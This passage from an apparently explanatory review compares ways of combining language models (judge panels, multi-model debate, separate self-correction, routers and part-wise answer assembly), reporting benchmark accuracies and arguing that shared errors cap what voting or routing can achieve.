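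Adding weak but different judges to strong ones had mixed results. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones scored 91.5% on the same pairs, slightly below the three frontier models alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the panel scored 71.3% and the three frontier models scored 68.0%. The three had lost most of their accuracy advantage on that set, which left more room for different judges to help.

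More complex ways of counting votes recover little of the lost information. Kohli compared the panel with a simulation in which the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently. The simulated panel scored about 94% on the first task, 22 percentage points above the real one. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating their error patterns, closed at most 11% of such gaps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested a procedure that uses a small labelled sample to choose a voting rule. It chose a simple majority vote for each of eight sets of factual claims.

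### Mixed teams in debate

A debate could in principle do better than a vote, because one model with the right answer and a good reason can persuade two that are wrong. But models that are wrong can also persuade ones that are right. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared teams of three copies of one model with mixed teams of three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three kinds of debate on questions with and without images. The numbers are average accuracies over three sets of questions.

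| Kind of debate | Questions | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | Text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| One model must oppose the other | Text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Each model reasons in a different way | Text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Du and colleagues' method | Images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| One model must oppose the other | Images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
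| Each model reasons in a different way | Images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed team beat the best single-model team in one of the six comparisons and tied with it in another. It was always far better than the worst single-model team. As with judging panels, mixing models protects a user who doesn't know which model to trust, but it seldom beats choosing the best model.

Making a model argue the opposite side often lowered accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on text questions fell from 51.0% for a single answer to 38.2% after such a debate. If the first answer is right, the opponent has to argue for a false one, and a weak model may accept it.

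Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In 17, at least one model had given the right answer, but the final step didn't select it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how many the debate caused. In many of the 65, all the models may have started out wrong, so a vote would have failed too.

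### Debate against nine separate answers

A debate among three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so comparing it with one answer from one model is unfair. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared it with a vote over nine separate answers, three from each model. The paper reports 230 mixed teams, which seem to include some that only voted. The main comparison covers 80 teams of three different open models. Each team answered 100 questions from each of four sets: two in mathematics, one from MMLU and one on everyday knowledge.

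Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The difference was small, at 1.04 points with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.6, and a second set of questions gave 0.93. On the MMLU questions, debate did no worse than voting, and teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher by debating. Both methods generated the same number of answers, but in the tests with single-model teams, debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens because each model had to read what the others had written.

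The debates did correct mistakes, and using different models seems to help. When most of a team started out wrong, mixed teams reached the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange. In a test with ten teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed about the same through the fifth round. Voting over more separate answers improved accuracy as much as debate did, or more.

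The most encouraging result for mixed teams comes from weak and middling models on the knowledge questions. In 19 pairings of a team with a question set, the team beat its best member by at least ten points after debating. The average gain in those pairings was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that users should pool votes from several small models and skip the debate.

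But it isn't clear how much of that gain comes from mixing, because the best member's score rests on a single answer, while the team had nine. Some of these models gain just as much from a vote over their own answers. LFM2.5-8B, for instance, got 61% of the MMLU questions right with one answer and 79% with a vote over nine. To credit the gain to mixing, the researchers would have to compare the team with a vote over nine answers from its best member.

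The researchers also had single-model teams write biographies of 40 computer scientists, which is closer to checking factual claims than multiple-choice questions are. A panel of other models compared each statement with a reference article. Among the statements the article could settle, 54.6% were right in a single biography, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% across nine separate biographies. The last figure is hard to interpret because the researchers pooled the statements from all nine drafts instead of voting on which to keep, so it doesn't show that a reader would receive a more accurate biography.

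Some reports of failed debates may reflect a technical fault. A debate's transcript grows with each round, and five of the models in this study ran out of room to reply. The scoring counted their empty answers as wrong. Fixing this reduced the apparent disadvantage of debate in single-model teams from 1.8 points to almost zero.

### Debate against separate self-correction

A model in a debate receives other models' arguments, but it also gets another chance to revise its answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested how much revision alone contributes. In one condition, ten models debated for three rounds. In the other, each of the ten revised its earlier answer without seeing the others' responses, and the team voted at the end. The table gives accuracy on difficult MMLU questions about physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

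| Team | One answer | After debate | After separate self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ten Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Ten Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Five Qwen, five Llama | – | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Five Llama, five Ministral | – | 48.0% | 54.5% |

Debate usually beat a single answer but lost to separate self-correction in every row, including those for both mixed teams. Each mixed team also scored well below a team made up of copies of its better model. The mixed teams were tested on only 100 questions, so the gaps of 3.4 and 6.5 points are rough.

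There were exceptions. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, the Llama and Ministral team scored 62.0% after debate and 50.0% after self-correction. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, also scored higher on the MMLU questions with debate (90.0%) than without it (87.0%). These results come from only one team and one model, but they are a reason not to assume that stronger models would share the three older models' pattern.

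Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity. They report that up to 85.5% of the models in a team adopted the previous round's most common answer. That percentage apparently includes models that already held the answer, and 87.2% of the Qwen models agreed with one another before the debate began. Agreement among the Qwen models ended at 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after separate self-correction, and this difference is a better sign of conformity. Accuracy was lower after debate.

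Debate also reduced the share of questions that at least one of the ten models in the mixed Qwen and Llama team got right, from 74.7% to 65.0%. When the models instead corrected their own answers separately, the share rose to 81.3%, though on four-option questions some of that rise may come from models switching to the right letter by luck.

An exchange between models may be more useful for deciding which answers to trust. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the checker. The procedure favoured about half of the answers. Of these, 59.0% were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest, which is a useful separation. In engineering, the favoured answers were right less often than the others, but there were only 25 engineering questions. The result doesn't show whether the exchange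 separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single verdict from Gemini would have.

### When every model is wrong

A vote can't choose an answer that nobody gave. Chen turns this into a limit on any method that picks one of several models' answers, whether by voting or with a router, a system that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-wrong rate

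The proof takes one step. If every model is wrong on a question, whichever answer the method picks is wrong too.

Average error correlation doesn't determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models, though people often use it to decide whether combining models is worthwhile. An invented example with three models, X, Y and Z, and four questions shows why.

| Question | Models that are wrong, first pattern | Models that are wrong, second pattern |
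|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | None |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, as independence would predict, so every correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 25% in the first pattern and zero in the second. A majority vote gets three of the four questions right in the first pattern, which is the most it could. In the second, it gets only one right if the wrong models agree, although a perfect router would get all four. A low all-wrong rate therefore means there is room for improvement, but voting may not achieve it.

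Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (plausible range 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model solved 83.6%, so a perfect router, which sends each problem to a model that can solve it, could have added 11.2 points. Standard statistical models that use only the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would miss just over 2% of the problems, less than half the actual rate.

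For each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. A perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly, would therefore have scored 100%, compared with 84.6% for the best single model. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this gap, since the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero to 12.7% when the options were removed. Users mostly ask questions without options, so the 12.7% figure is the better guide for them.

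Real methods fell far short of the limit. Chen tested four routers with 15 models on a set of easier questions, and none did meaningfully better than always using the best model. One router, a language model that read a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model every time. Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

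Mixing models helped when they were about equally accurate. In one test, combining three answers from different models gave an accuracy 2.7 points higher than combining three answers from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the best model's own answers, so the three answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes with the mixed panel and 1.2 with the best model. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. This is the best evidence here that a mixed panel can beat repeated use of one good model, but assembling such a panel requires knowing which models are about equally accurate.

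### Answers that no model gave

The limit applies only to methods that pick an existing answer, and models that revise their answers can exceed it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic tests, at least one of ten Qwen models was right at first on only 39.7% of problems, but the team scored 58.8% after debate and 61.0% after each model corrected its own answer separately. However, the prompt had asked for brief first answers, and the problems required calculations, which a model can redo, rather than recalled facts.

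A system can also get past the limit by combining parts of several answers. Suppose one model says that the United States entered World War II in 1942 after Pearl Harbor, and another says 1941 after the sinking of the Lusitania. Both answers are wrong, but the first has the right event and the second has the right year. A system that checks each part separately could assemble a correct answer, if its checkers can tell which parts are right.

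*Beyond Self-Checking* describes Sup, a system in which models answer questions, check one another's work, and pass the parts that hold up to a final step that combines them. Using nine models on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Sup scored 52.15%, 7.41 percentage points above the best single model and 2.92 above a method that selected among the nine answers by confidence. Sup correctly answered three questions that all nine models had missed.

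Those three answers show that Chen's limit doesn't apply to every way of combining models, which is consistent with how Chen defines it. But they make up only 0.2% of the questions. Sup's lead over selecting by confidence is about 40 questions, so it gained far more on questions that at least one model had answered correctly. The three answers may not even show that combining parts works, because all nine models could have missed several hundred of these questions, and a second attempt at that many would probably get a few right by luck. A fairer test would give one of the models another try at every question that all nine had missed.

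Checking and correcting an answer in parts could matter more for long texts, where only one or two statements may be wrong. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) compare answers from different models and correct only the doubtful passages, since rewriting the whole text can spoil accurate ones. Like any comparison of answers, this method misses errors that all the models share, such as the same false date.
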